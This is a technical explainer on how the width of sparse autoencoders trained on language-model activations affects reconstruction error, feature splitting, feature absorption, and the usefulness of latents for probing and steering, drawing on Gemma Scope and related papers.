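# How the Width of a Sparse Autoencoder Affects Probing and Steering

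## What a sparse autoencoder is and what its width controls

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can understand. Each part is an entry in a learned dictionary. The number of entries is the SAE's width, and researchers choose it before training. Published dictionaries range from about 500 to 34 million entries.

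Sparse autoencoders descend from sparse coding, a method from neuroscience and signal processing that describes a signal as a sum of a few elements from a large set. Two papers from autumn 2023, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues) and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, established them as a tool for language models. People mostly want to use a sparse autoencoder's dictionary to detect a concept in what the model is processing (probing) and to change what the model does (steering).

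### Activations, the residual stream and mixed neurons

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token it holds a vector, a list of numbers, and updates that vector layer by layer. These intermediate vectors are the model's activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector on its own. Neither overwrites the vector. Each reads it, computes something and adds the result back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

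$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector after attention has made its addition. The running total $h$ is the residual stream. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google on which researchers have tested a great many SAEs, it has 2,304 numbers per token.

A single neuron, one unit inside an MLP, usually doesn't correspond to a single concept. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in a one-layer language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in activation space. Each neuron then contributes to many of these directions. The directions are only nearly perpendicular, so they overlap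 slightly, but the concepts seldom interfere with each other because only a few are present at a time.

Superposition is still a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress, and it can't be the only source of mixed neurons. Bricken and colleagues give a toy case with a single on-off neuron and four equally likely, mutually exclusive features of the text, each predicting a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model can't tell the other three apart, and the average prediction loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires for two, the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron even though nothing is in superposition.

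Recent work has made it less clear how hard neurons are to interpret. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) had Claude 3 Opus write explanations for 100 random dictionary entries and 100 random neurons of Claude 3 Sonnet, then predict unseen activations from those explanations. The predictions were much better for the dictionary entries. But the more recent *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports the finding in its title, where "memories" means the model's own MLP units. That finding doesn't extend to the residual stream, where most of the SAEs in the width debate are used. No operation there singles out individual coordinates, so there is little reason for a concept to line up with one of them.

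### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE takes an activation $x$ of $n$ numbers and passes it through two steps. In the notation of Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*,

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder, on the left, turns the activation into $M$ values, one for each dictionary entry, most of them zero. The decoder, on the right, adds up the entries in those proportions to rebuild the activation. Written out, the second equation is a sum:

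$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent. It has an activation value $f_i(x)$ on each input $x$ and a decoder direction $d_i$, the vector it contributes when it is active. Many papers call latents "features". Lieberum and colleagues prefer "latent" to distinguish what the SAE learns from the concepts the language model may use. This distinction is central to the question of width.

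Training runs the language model over a large body of text, collects activations and adjusts the SAE's weights to reduce a loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises codes that use too much of the dictionary, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty. Training uses no labels, so a latent for a concept such as sentiment or French appears only if it helps the SAE reconstruct activations while keeping the penalty low.

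SAEs differ in the function $\sigma$ and the penalty $S$ they use to enforce sparsity. A ReLU SAE sets negative values to zero and penalises the sum of the remaining values (the L1 penalty). A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest values, zeroes the rest and needs no penalty. A JumpReLU SAE zeroes every value below a threshold, which it learns separately for each latent, and penalises the number of values that remain. Researchers usually fix the decoder directions at length 1, because an SAE trained with the L1 penalty could otherwise lower the penalty just by shrinking the values and lengthening the directions to match.

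Width is $M$, the number of latents. The expansion factor is width divided by the size of the activation, $M/n$. An activation in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers, so a dictionary of 16,384 latents has an expansion factor of about 7, and one of 1,048,576 latents has a factor of about 455. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token, and it is chosen separately from width. At an L0 of 100, a person reading the code sees an average of 100 active latents per token with either dictionary, which is roughly one latent in 160 for the smaller and one in 10,000 for the larger.

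Nominal width can overstate the number of working latents, because some latents die, meaning they stop activating on any input. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) counts a latent as dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens. Using a similar test, Templeton and colleagues found about 2% of latents dead in their SAE with 1 million latents, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million, which leaves about 12 million working latents in the largest. These deaths are at least partly due to how the SAEs were trained. Gao and colleagues used a different initialisation and an extra loss term to revive dead latents, and only 7% were dead in their SAE with 16 million latents.

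### A dictionary of four latents

In a toy example, a model's activations have two numbers, the first axis standing for French text and the second for cooking. The SAE has four latents, so its width is 4 and its expansion factor is 2. The decoder directions are $d_1=(1,0)$, $d_2=(0,1)$, $d_3=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and $d_4=(-1,0)$. The encoder uses the same four directions, and all biases are zero. A token from a French recipe has the activation $x=(3,4)$.

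The encoder multiplies $x$ by each direction and gets 3, 4, 5 and −3. ReLU turns the −3 into 0 and leaves the others unchanged, so the decoder outputs $3d_1+4d_2+5d_3=(6,8)$, which is twice $x$. (Training would move the weights and biases away from such a bad setting.) TopK with $k=1$ keeps only the 5, so the decoder outputs $5d_3=(3,4)$, which is exactly $x$. JumpReLU with every threshold at 4.5 gives the same result.

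Without the third latent, TopK with $k=1$ keeps the cooking latent and outputs $(0,4)$, giving a squared error of $3^2=9$. If activations average zero, always predicting the mean would give an error of 25, so the normalised error is 36%. This smaller dictionary needs two active latents to reconstruct the token exactly. The basic trade in widening a dictionary is therefore more latents in exchange for better accuracy at a fixed L0. The L1 penalty also favours the extra latent, since representing the token with separate French and cooking latents incurs a penalty of $3+4=7$ units, compared with 5 for the French cooking latent.

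The L1 penalty makes even the third latent's value too small. When only that latent is active, at value $a$, the loss is $(5-a)^2+\lambda a$, which is smallest at $a = 5-\lambda/2$ rather than at the true value of 5, even though the latent's direction is exactly right. Researchers call this shrinkage. TopK and JumpReLU avoid it because neither penalizes the size of a value.

With three latents, two are active on this token, one for French and one for cooking. With four latents, only the one for French cooking is active, so latent 1 is inactive even though the token is plainly French. The wider autoencoder has gained a detector for French recipes, but its detector for French now misses them.

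### Probing and steering with latents

A k-sparse probe puts a number on this. It is a classifier for one concept that may look at only $k$ latents. To build one, a researcher gathers texts with and without the concept, computes each latent's mean activation on both groups and keeps the $k$ latents whose means differ most. A logistic regression on those $k$ values then gives the probability that the concept is present:

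$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_{i\in K} w_i z_i)}}$$

Here $K$ is the chosen set of latents, $z_i$ is the activation of latent $i$ on the text, and the regression fits $w_i$ and $b$. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, averages each latent's activation over the tokens of a text and runs the procedure with $k$ of 1, 2 and 5 on 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising a profession from a short biography or the programming language of a file. Each task has 4,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples. At $k=1$ the score shows whether some single latent tracks the concept. Gao and colleagues use a similar method, fitting a one-latent probe to every latent and keeping the best.

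Users can always apply an ordinary linear probe to the whole activation instead of using an SAE. Barez and colleagues consider the probe the more direct tool when the user already knows which concept to look for.

Steering with a latent comes in two forms. The simpler one adds a multiple of the decoder direction to the activation:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_i$$

The other, clamping, sets the latent to a chosen value $c$ and leaves the rest of the activation as it was, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct:

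$$x' = x + (c - f_i(x))\, d_i$$

Addition applies the same change at every token, while the change from clamping depends on how active the latent already is. Templeton and colleagues clamped a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its maximum natural value, and Claude 3 Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge. When they clamped a latent for programming errors to three times its maximum, the model produced an error message for code that had no bug.

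Clamping latents to zero is called ablation, and users do it to remove a concept. Karvonen and colleagues point out that ablation is a stricter test than steering. Steering a few latents can change behaviour even if the concept is spread over many, but ablation removes the concept only if the user has found every latent that carries it.

### Gemma Scope

Training SAEs at many widths takes a lot of compute, so much of the public evidence on width comes from one set of SAEs, Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind released in 2024 for its Gemma 2 models. It contains more than 400 JumpReLU SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions at different sparsity levels. Their widths are powers of two from $2^{14}$ (about 16,000) to $2^{20}$ (about 1 million). All seven widths are available at only two places, the residual stream at layer 12 of the 2B model and at layer 20 of the 9B model, which is why studies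 of width so often use those two layers. Comparisons across widths are somewhat confounded by the amount of training data, since Lieberum and colleagues trained the narrowest SAEs on 4 billion tokens and the million-latent ones on 16 billion.

*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) still uses the suite's layer-12 dictionaries as a test bed. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the suite's successor, which covers the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, again with widths from about 16,000 to 1 million. In *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the guide to one part of the release, Google generally recommends 64,000 or 256,000 latents.

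That advice makes sense because reconstruction is not all that matters. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* likens the number of latents to a "knob" for the resolution at which one views a model, and finer resolution does lower the error. But Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent could reconstruct everything perfectly and have no structure worth studying. In the two-number model, if 360 latents are spaced one degree apart around the circle, a single active latent can reconstruct any activation with a squared error below 0.01% of its squared length. The code then contains only the activation's direction and length, which were known before anyone trained an SAE.

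Real dictionaries are far from that limit. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, some measures of quality rose with width while others fell. This raises the question of whether a larger dictionary gives a user better latents for a task or only more of them.

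## How reconstruction error falls as width grows

Reconstruction error falls smoothly as a dictionary gets wider, but it falls slowly, and part of it hardly moves. The standard measurement comes from OpenAI, where Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on GPT-4's residual stream, five-sixths of the way through the network. They varied the number of latents $n$ and the number of active latents $k$, trained each SAE until its error stopped improving, and fitted one formula to the results:

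$$L(n,k) = e^{\alpha}\,k^{\beta_k}\,n^{\,\beta_n+\gamma\ln k} \;+\; e^{\zeta}\,k^{\eta}$$

$L$ is the normalised error, where 1 means no better than always predicting the mean. The first term shrinks as the dictionary widens, but the second doesn't contain $n$, so under this formula the error can't fall below it, however wide the dictionary.

| Constant | Value | What it sets |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | −0.50 | Overall level of the shrinking part |
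| $\beta_k$ | 0.26 | How that level changes with $k$, before the $\gamma$ term |
| $\beta_n$ | −0.017 | How fast the shrinking part falls with width when $k=1$ |
| $\gamma$ | −0.042 | How much faster it falls with width as $k$ grows |
| $\zeta$ | −1.32 | Level of the floor |
| $\eta$ | −0.085 | How the floor drops as $k$ grows |

The formula is easier to read with $k$ fixed. At $k=32$ it becomes

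$$L(n,32) \approx 1.49\,n^{-0.163} + 0.20$$

With $2^{14}$ latents, the error is about 0.31 + 0.20 = 0.51. With $2^{20}$ latents, 64 times as many, it is about 0.16 + 0.20 = 0.36. The first term shrinks by roughly 11% each time the width doubles, and halving it takes about 71 times as many latents.

| Latents | Error at $k=32$ | Error at $k=128$ |
|---|---|---|
| $2^{14}$ (16,384) | 0.51 | 0.43 |
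| $2^{17}$ (131,072) | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| $2^{20}$ (1,048,576) | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| $2^{24}$ (16,777,216) | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Floor | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The $2^{24}$ row is an extrapolation because Gao and colleagues left their 16-million-latent SAE out of the series, as they didn't have the compute to train it to convergence. If the formula held up to a billion latents, the error at $k=32$ would still be 0.25.

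Allowing more active latents (a larger $k$) also lowers the error, because the $\gamma$ term outweighs the positive $\beta_k$ at any practical width. At $2^{14}$ latents, raising $k$ from 32 to 128 lowers the error about as much as making the dictionary six times wider. The two changes also reinforce each other. At $k=128$, doubling the width removes about 14% of the part of the error that shrinks with width, compared with 11% at $k=32$. These trends hold only while $k$ is small compared with the number of dimensions in the activation, because reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches that number.

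OpenAI fitted its formula to only one layer of GPT-4, so it may not hold elsewhere. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) refitted the formula without its floor to 844 Gemma Scope SAEs, covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Five-sixths of the way through each model, the depth OpenAI used, the width exponent at $k=50$ was within about 0.03 of the 0.181 that the GPT-4 fit implies. It was lower in the middle and final layers, so the same increase in width reduced error less there. If GPT-4 resembles Gemma, OpenAI may therefore have chosen a layer where widening helps more than it does in those layers. These exponents are rough, because most layers have SAEs at only two widths and Google trained the wider ones on more tokens.

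### Larger models and the language model's own loss

Larger language models need wider SAEs to reach the same reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues found this by training SAEs with $k=32$ on a series of models that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup, up to GPT-4 itself. The scaling exponent was also worse for larger models, so the ratio of the latents a large model needs to those a small model needs grows as the target error falls. A width that works well on a 2-billion-parameter model therefore doesn't carry over to a frontier model, even at the same $k$.

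Squared error also weights all directions in activation space equally, although some affect the model's output far more than others. Researchers therefore also replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, run the rest of the language model, and measure how much its prediction loss rises. Lieberum and colleagues call this increase delta loss. In OpenAI's experiments, it closely tracked reconstruction error, following a clean power law, as long as sparsity stayed fixed and only width varied.

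Among Gemma Scope's SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with widths from $2^{14}$ to $2^{19}$, the wider ones harm the model's predictions less at a given L0. The amount of training data can't explain most of this pattern, because all the SAEs of width $2^{15}$ and above were trained on the same 8 billion tokens. If anything, equal data puts the wider SAEs at a disadvantage, since they take longer to converge. McDougall and colleagues found the same ordering in Gemma 3 1B, where automated interpretability scores for the latents hardly changed with width.

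At similar normalised error, SAEs on the residual stream raise the model's loss more than SAEs on attention or MLP outputs do. Lieberum and colleagues suggest this is because everything that earlier layers pass to later ones goes through the residual stream, while a single attention or MLP output is a small addition to it.

How good the best reconstructions look depends a lot on the measure. When the 16-million-latent SAE's reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute. Another common score compares the resulting increase in loss with the increase from setting the activations to zero, and on that score the same SAE recovers 98.2% of the loss. Gao and colleagues prefer the first measure because zeroing the residual stream is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison.

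### What makes up the floor

Gao and colleagues at first expected that their formula for reconstruction error would not need a floor, a term that does not shrink as width grows. A language model's loss has a floor because text is partly unpredictable, but an SAE only has to copy its input, and a large enough SAE can do that perfectly. Gao and colleagues kept the term because the fits were substantially worse without it.

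They guess that activations contain a spectrum of components, some with much less structure than others. To test the unstructured extreme, they trained SAEs on 768-dimensional random Gaussian vectors, the same size as GPT-2 small's activations. The error fell with width to the power −0.04, compared with about −0.26 on real GPT-2 small activations. Doubling the width therefore removed under 3% of the error on noise and about 16% on real activations. The error from a component as unstructured as noise would look constant over any range of widths that anyone can train, so the apparent floor may be a very slow decline rather than a true limit.

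Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much of the error vector $x-\hat{x}$ a linear function of the activation can predict. They called the predictable part linear error and the rest nonlinear error.

The French and cooking example from the previous section shows why linear and nonlinear error might have different causes. Suppose the dictionary has a latent for cooking and none for French. The token at $(3,4)$ is reconstructed as $(0,4)$, with an error of $(3,0)$. The error on every token is its French component, so one fixed matrix predicts it exactly. Now suppose the dictionary has both latents but only one may be active. The token at $(3,4)$ still loses its French component, but a token at $(4,3)$ loses its cooking component instead. No single matrix predicts the error on every token, because the lost component is whichever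 is smaller. A missing direction therefore produces linear error, while a bad choice among existing directions produces error that is at least partly nonlinear.

To measure the two parts, Engels and colleagues collected about 247,000 activations from each setting, fitted the regression on 150,000 of them and tested it on the remainder. It explained between 15% and 72% of the error, depending on the SAE, and less for wider ones. They then added the predicted error back to the reconstruction and measured what was still missing:

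$$\text{nonlinear error} = 1 - R^2\big(x,\; \hat{x} + Bx\big)$$

where $B$ is the fitted matrix and $R^2$ is the share of variance explained. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of the 9B model, this quantity stayed roughly constant at a fixed L0 while width grew by well over a factor of ten. The linear part did the shrinking. The pattern also held token by token, and large SAEs mostly failed on the same tokens as small ones.

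They interpret the error as the sum of three pieces: concepts the dictionary hasn't learned yet, a dense part of the activation that no sparse code captures, and inaccuracy the SAE introduces when it represents concepts it has learned. Widening the SAE removes only the first piece. On this account, the linear error is mostly unlearned concepts plus the dense part, and the nonlinear error is mostly introduced by the SAE.

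Several checks support the idea that the linear and nonlinear errors differ. New SAEs trained on each part left 59% of the nonlinear error and 54% of the linear error unexplained, and the latents from the nonlinear part were about 5 percentage points less interpretable, so the differences are small but real. A slower, more careful method of choosing the active latents cut the total error by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so a poor encoder doesn't seem to be the main cause of the nonlinear error. Both kinds of error, however, raised the language model's loss roughly in proportion to their size.

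The evidence for the three-piece account is less secure. Engels and colleagues tested it on artificial activations built from an SAE's own reconstructions, adding known amounts of noise, and their estimates tracked the noise well. The method failed when they built the artificial activations from random directions instead. At the other layers they examined, the nonlinear error fell somewhat with width, though those layers have too few SAEs to be sure. The nonlinear error has therefore been found to stay flat only at two middle layers, and the "flat line" continuing to larger widths is still a hypothesis.

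Zaher and colleagues propose a geometric explanation for part of the error floor. A layer's activations may lie near a curved surface in activation space. With $k$ active latents, a reconstruction lies in a flat region of at most $k$ dimensions, and a curved surface bends away from any flat region that touches it. The surface's curvature and number of dimensions are strongly correlated across Gemma's layers, so the team couldn't separate their effects using Gemma's SAEs alone. To vary the two independently, they generated 150 artificial surfaces and trained TopK SAEs on each at five widths.

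Among the surfaces with at least seven dimensions, the number of dimensions alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast error fell with width, and curvature alone explained 9%. For the error left at the largest width, curvature explained 51% of the variation and the number of dimensions explained 23%. In Gemma, only six layers had enough widths to estimate an error floor. The fitted floors at those layers followed the same order as curvature and dimension. Zaher and colleagues leave open whether the remaining error would persist at infinite width.

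### When a concept is a curved surface

Curvature may also affect what the added latents represent. Some concepts seem to need more than one dimension, whereas this report has so far treated each concept as a single direction that is present to some degree or absent. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work that found circular representations in Mistral and Llama models. A circle is a natural layout for something cyclical, such as the days of the week.

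Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out how this could affect an SAE as it widens. ("Manifold" is the mathematical word for such a curve or surface.) They start with the simple case in which every concept is a single direction that is either on or off. One latent is then enough to reconstruct a concept, and a second adds nothing. The loss for $N$ latents is therefore lowest when each of the $N$ most frequent concepts gets one latent, so a wider SAE always contains more concepts, added in order of frequency.

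A circular feature can use more latents before the loss levels off. When Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on points around a circle, the loss kept falling as they went from 4 latents to 8 to 24, with each latent active on a shorter arc. The loss levelled off only after the SAE had used dozens of latents on the circle, each of which could have represented a rarer concept instead.

Whether this gets out of hand depends on two rates. Suppose the $i$-th most common concept occurs with frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a concept with $n_i$ latents is proportional to $n_i^{-\beta}$. (These are not the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of OpenAI's formula.) Training then has to minimise

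$$\sum_i p_i\, n_i^{-\beta} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

At the best allocation, one more latent lowers the total loss by the same amount wherever it goes. This makes $p_i\,n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$ equal across concepts, so

$$n_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

If $\beta < \alpha$, the exponent is steeper than −1 and the sum over all concepts converges. The most common concepts then take up a fixed share of the latents however wide the dictionary gets. The number of concepts with at least one latent grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, so the number of concepts per latent goes to zero. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, for example, ten times as many latents would represent only five times as many concepts. If $\alpha < \beta$, the number of concepts with at least one latent grows in proportion to $N$, so curved concepts don't slow the growth in the long run.

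A single curved concept can take up most of a dictionary's latents. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which only the most frequent concept was curved and every other concept needed just one latent. With $\beta$ far below $\alpha$, about 97 million of the dictionary's 100 million latents went to the curved concept, leaving about 3 million to represent the others.

Nobody knows the two rates for a real language model. To estimate $\alpha$, the team ranked the latents of some Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they activate. The frequencies fell with rank at slopes between −0.57 and −0.74, from which the team inferred an $\alpha$ of 0.5 to 0.7. This looks like a mistake, because by their own definition the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$, which would make $\alpha$ negative and the condition $\beta < \alpha$ impossible to meet. Either way, the estimate is weak because latents don't match concepts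 one to one.

On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05, and the loss kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents. But a hollow sphere represents a concept that always appears at exactly the same strength. When they let the strength vary, as it probably does in real models, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. They consider this the strongest argument that the problem doesn't arise in practice.

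They also looked for crowding, because if thousands of latents covered one low-dimensional surface, many would point in almost the same direction as their nearest neighbour. Few did at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a near-duplicate (a cosine similarity above 0.97), but in the SAE the team examined closely, all of these near-duplicates were dead. An SAE trained on the vision model Inception-v1 had many more close pairs, although these could be plain duplicates. The Gemma result is evidence against dense covering of simple curves, but weaker evidence about surfaces with many dimensions, where many latents can fit without crowding.

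A milder form of covering does seem to happen. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that individual latents respond to restricted regions of a concept's surface, and that only the whole group captures its shape. A user who picks one latent from such a group therefore gets a detector for only part of the concept. This result doesn't show that the groups keep growing with width, or that they displace rarer concepts.

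### Why low error does not prove usefulness

The infinitely wide SAE with one active latent, mentioned in the previous section, has a finite version that is easy to build for a fixed dataset. The million-latent Gemma Scope SAEs were trained on 16 billion tokens. A dictionary with one latent per token, each pointing along that token's activation, would reconstruct every training activation exactly with $k=1$, because each activation would switch on its own latent. But each latent would represent only one token in one document, so the dictionary would be a list of the data. Using it to find French text would first require working out which of the 16 billion latents came from French documents.

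This limit is consistent with the floor because the error gets near the limit only at enormous widths. Suppose activations pointed in every direction of the 2,304-dimensional space of Gemma 2 2B. For one active latent to bring the squared error down to 1%, every possible activation would need a latent within about six degrees of it, which would take more than $10^{2300}$ latents. Real activations occupy much less of the space, but the calculation shows how an error can be removable in principle and still look fixed at every width anyone will train.

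The same effect occurs to a small degree at ordinary widths. Gao and colleagues warn that comparing error across widths isn't quite fair, because a wider dictionary is a looser bottleneck. With 32 active latents per token, the choice of active latents can carry about 330 bits in a dictionary of $2^{14}$ and about 522 bits in one of $2^{20}$. The extra bits allow a closer reconstruction even if the new latents mean nothing. They showed this directly with random noise, where error fell as width grew even though the data had no structure to find. For this reason, they also tested their latents in other ways, including with one-latent probes.

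We also can't tell from the shape of the curve whether the added latents find new concepts or represent ones already found. In the model of Michaud and colleagues, loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$ in the first case and as $N^{-\beta}$ in the second. Both are power laws, so both appear as straight lines on a log-log plot.

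## How one concept is divided among several latents as width grows

Researchers compare SAEs of different widths trained on the same activations to see what the added latents respond to. Bricken and colleagues compared SAEs with 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents, trained on the MLP activations of a one-layer language model. The smallest SAE had a single latent for base64, which encodes binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The middle one had three base64 latents, and the largest had many more. Bricken and colleagues called this pattern feature splitting.

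Together, the three latents in the middle dictionary cover what the single latent covered before. One activates mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. Both promote nearly the same next tokens, but the digit latent promotes digits much less. This is because the tokenizer normally merges two neighbouring digits into one token, so a single-digit token seldom comes just before another. The third latent looked arbitrary until the team noticed that it responds strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is six spaces in base64. It activates on base64 strings that encode ASCII text, a distinction nobody had thought to look for.

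Latents for the word "the" divide in a similar way. In the 512-latent dictionary, a latent for "the" in mathematical prose promotes general mathematical words such as "denominator" and "theorem". The 16,384-latent dictionary has one latent for "the" in machine learning, which promotes "dataset" and "classifier", and another for "the" in abstract algebra, which promotes "quotient" and "subgroup". One of the wider dictionaries has more than a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts. Latents can merge as well as split as the dictionary gets wider, so the divisions don't form a neat tree.

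Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would contain a set of "true features". Many of these would form tight clusters, pointing in similar directions because they have similar effects on the next token. A narrow dictionary would then summarize the model, and widening it would reveal real detail.

Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, offered a different explanation. Suppose the model has one direction for "the" and another for mathematical text, but none for the two together. An SAE could still learn a latent for "the" in mathematics, because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active latent than for two. A wider dictionary has room for rarer combinations, so its latents would become more specific even if the model had no directions that specific.

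Some recent evidence favours Till's explanation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compared transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict an MLP's output from its input, at about 4,000 and 32,000 latents. It reports that the number of live latents grew almost in proportion to dictionary size, and a separate check indicated that the growth came from splitting rather than from new concepts. A method that decomposes the model's weights instead of its activations levelled off at 6,500 to 7,000 live components, however many were available. A weight component needn't correspond to a concept, so the comparison is only suggestive.

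### How "short" absorbs "starts with S"

Splitting can also leave the general latent in place but stop it from firing on some inputs that contain its concept. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, called this feature absorption and traced it to one concept implying another. For example, the token "short" starts with S, so any activation that contains the concept "short" also contains "starts with S".

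Let $s$ and $t$ be perpendicular unit vectors, where $s$ is the direction for "starts with S" and $t$ is the direction for "short". If we ignore everything else about the tokens, the activation is $s+t$ on "short" and $s$ on any other S word. The obvious dictionary has one latent with decoder direction $s$ and another with decoder direction $t$. Both activate at 1 on "short", so the L1 penalty there is 2 units.

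The SAE can also reconstruct the same activations if the "short" latent has the decoder direction $s+t$, which supplies both parts, and the encoder of the "starts with S" latent changes from $s$ to $s-t$. On "short", the "starts with S" latent then gets $(s-t)\cdot(s+t)=1-1=0$ and stays inactive. On any other S word, it still gets $(s-t)\cdot s=1$.

| Token | Separate latents: "starts with S", "short" | After absorption: "starts with S", "short" |
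|---|---|---|
| "short" | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Another S word | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Any other word | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every token exactly, but the second uses one latent on "short" where the first uses two. To show that training leads from one to the other, Chanin and colleagues connect them with a number $\delta$ that runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The general latent's encoder is $s-\delta t$, and the specific latent's decoder direction is $t+\delta s$. On "short" the activations are $1-\delta$ and $1$, and the output is

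$$(1-\delta)\,s + (t+\delta s) = s+t$$

so the reconstruction stays perfect all the way along. If $p_{11}$ is the probability of "short" and $p_{10}$ the probability of any other S word, the expected penalty is

$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

The penalty falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, from $2p_{11}+p_{10}$ to $p_{11}+p_{10}$. If the specific concept is present on 5% of tokens and the general one on 25%, the penalty falls from 0.30 to 0.25. The penalty's gradient therefore favors increasing $\delta$ at every point, and reconstruction error does not counteract it.

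The derivation lets the direction $s+t$ have length $\sqrt2$, but most SAEs fix decoder directions at length 1. Under that constraint, the "short" latent must activate at about 1.41, so absorption reduces the penalty on "short" from 2 to 1.41 instead of to 1. A JumpReLU SAE penalises the number of active latents, so its penalty still falls from 2 to 1. In a TopK SAE, absorption frees one of the $k$ places for another latent, which lowers the reconstruction error.

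This can happen only if the dictionary has a latent for "short". Without one, the general latent must activate to supply $s$ on that token, and the part along $t$ becomes reconstruction error. A wider dictionary has latents for more words, and each can supply $s$ on its own word in place of the general latent. Suppose 1,000 tokens start with S and the $r$-th most common has a frequency proportional to $1/r$. If the ten most common have their own latents and absorption is complete, the general latent does not activate on 39% of the occurrences of S words. If the hundred most common have their own latents, this rises to 69%.

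Absorption can occur even when an SAE has no more latents than there are concepts. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on artificial activations made from four concepts. The SAE recovered all four exactly when the concepts occurred independently, but absorption occurred when one concept appeared only alongside a more common one.

Absorption was partial when the data was less regular. When the general concept varied in strength, its latent still activated alongside the specific concept, but at about 0.2 instead of 1, and not at all when the general concept was somewhat weaker than usual. Absorption can also occur when the specific concept doesn't always imply the general one. When the specific concept appeared by itself 5% of the time, the general latent activated at 0.67 when both were present.

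The proof covers only perpendicular directions and one family of weights. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives more general conditions that hold at any optimum of dictionary learning with an L1 penalty, whatever process produced the data. One is that no latent activates only while some other latent is active. A latent for "short" would activate only while an intact latent for "starts with S" was active, so an optimal dictionary can't contain both. Splitting is therefore poor evidence about whether the language model itself organizes specific concepts under general ones. Dorrell also derives the extreme case described earlier, in which a very wide dictionary has a latent for every distinct direction in the data.

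### Absorption in real dictionaries

First letters are a convenient test because the right answer is known for every token. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B prompts with worked examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to give. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the residual-stream activations at the new word, then found the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. They did this for every Gemma Scope residual-stream SAE with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

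Most letters had one or two latents that stood out, but no SAE's latents matched the linear probes on F1. This score combines precision (the share of detections that are right) with recall (the share of true cases that are detected). Latents in SAEs with a low L0 tended to have high precision and low recall, while those in SAEs with a high L0 tended to have the reverse. The best average scores came at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, though the best L0 differed from letter to letter.

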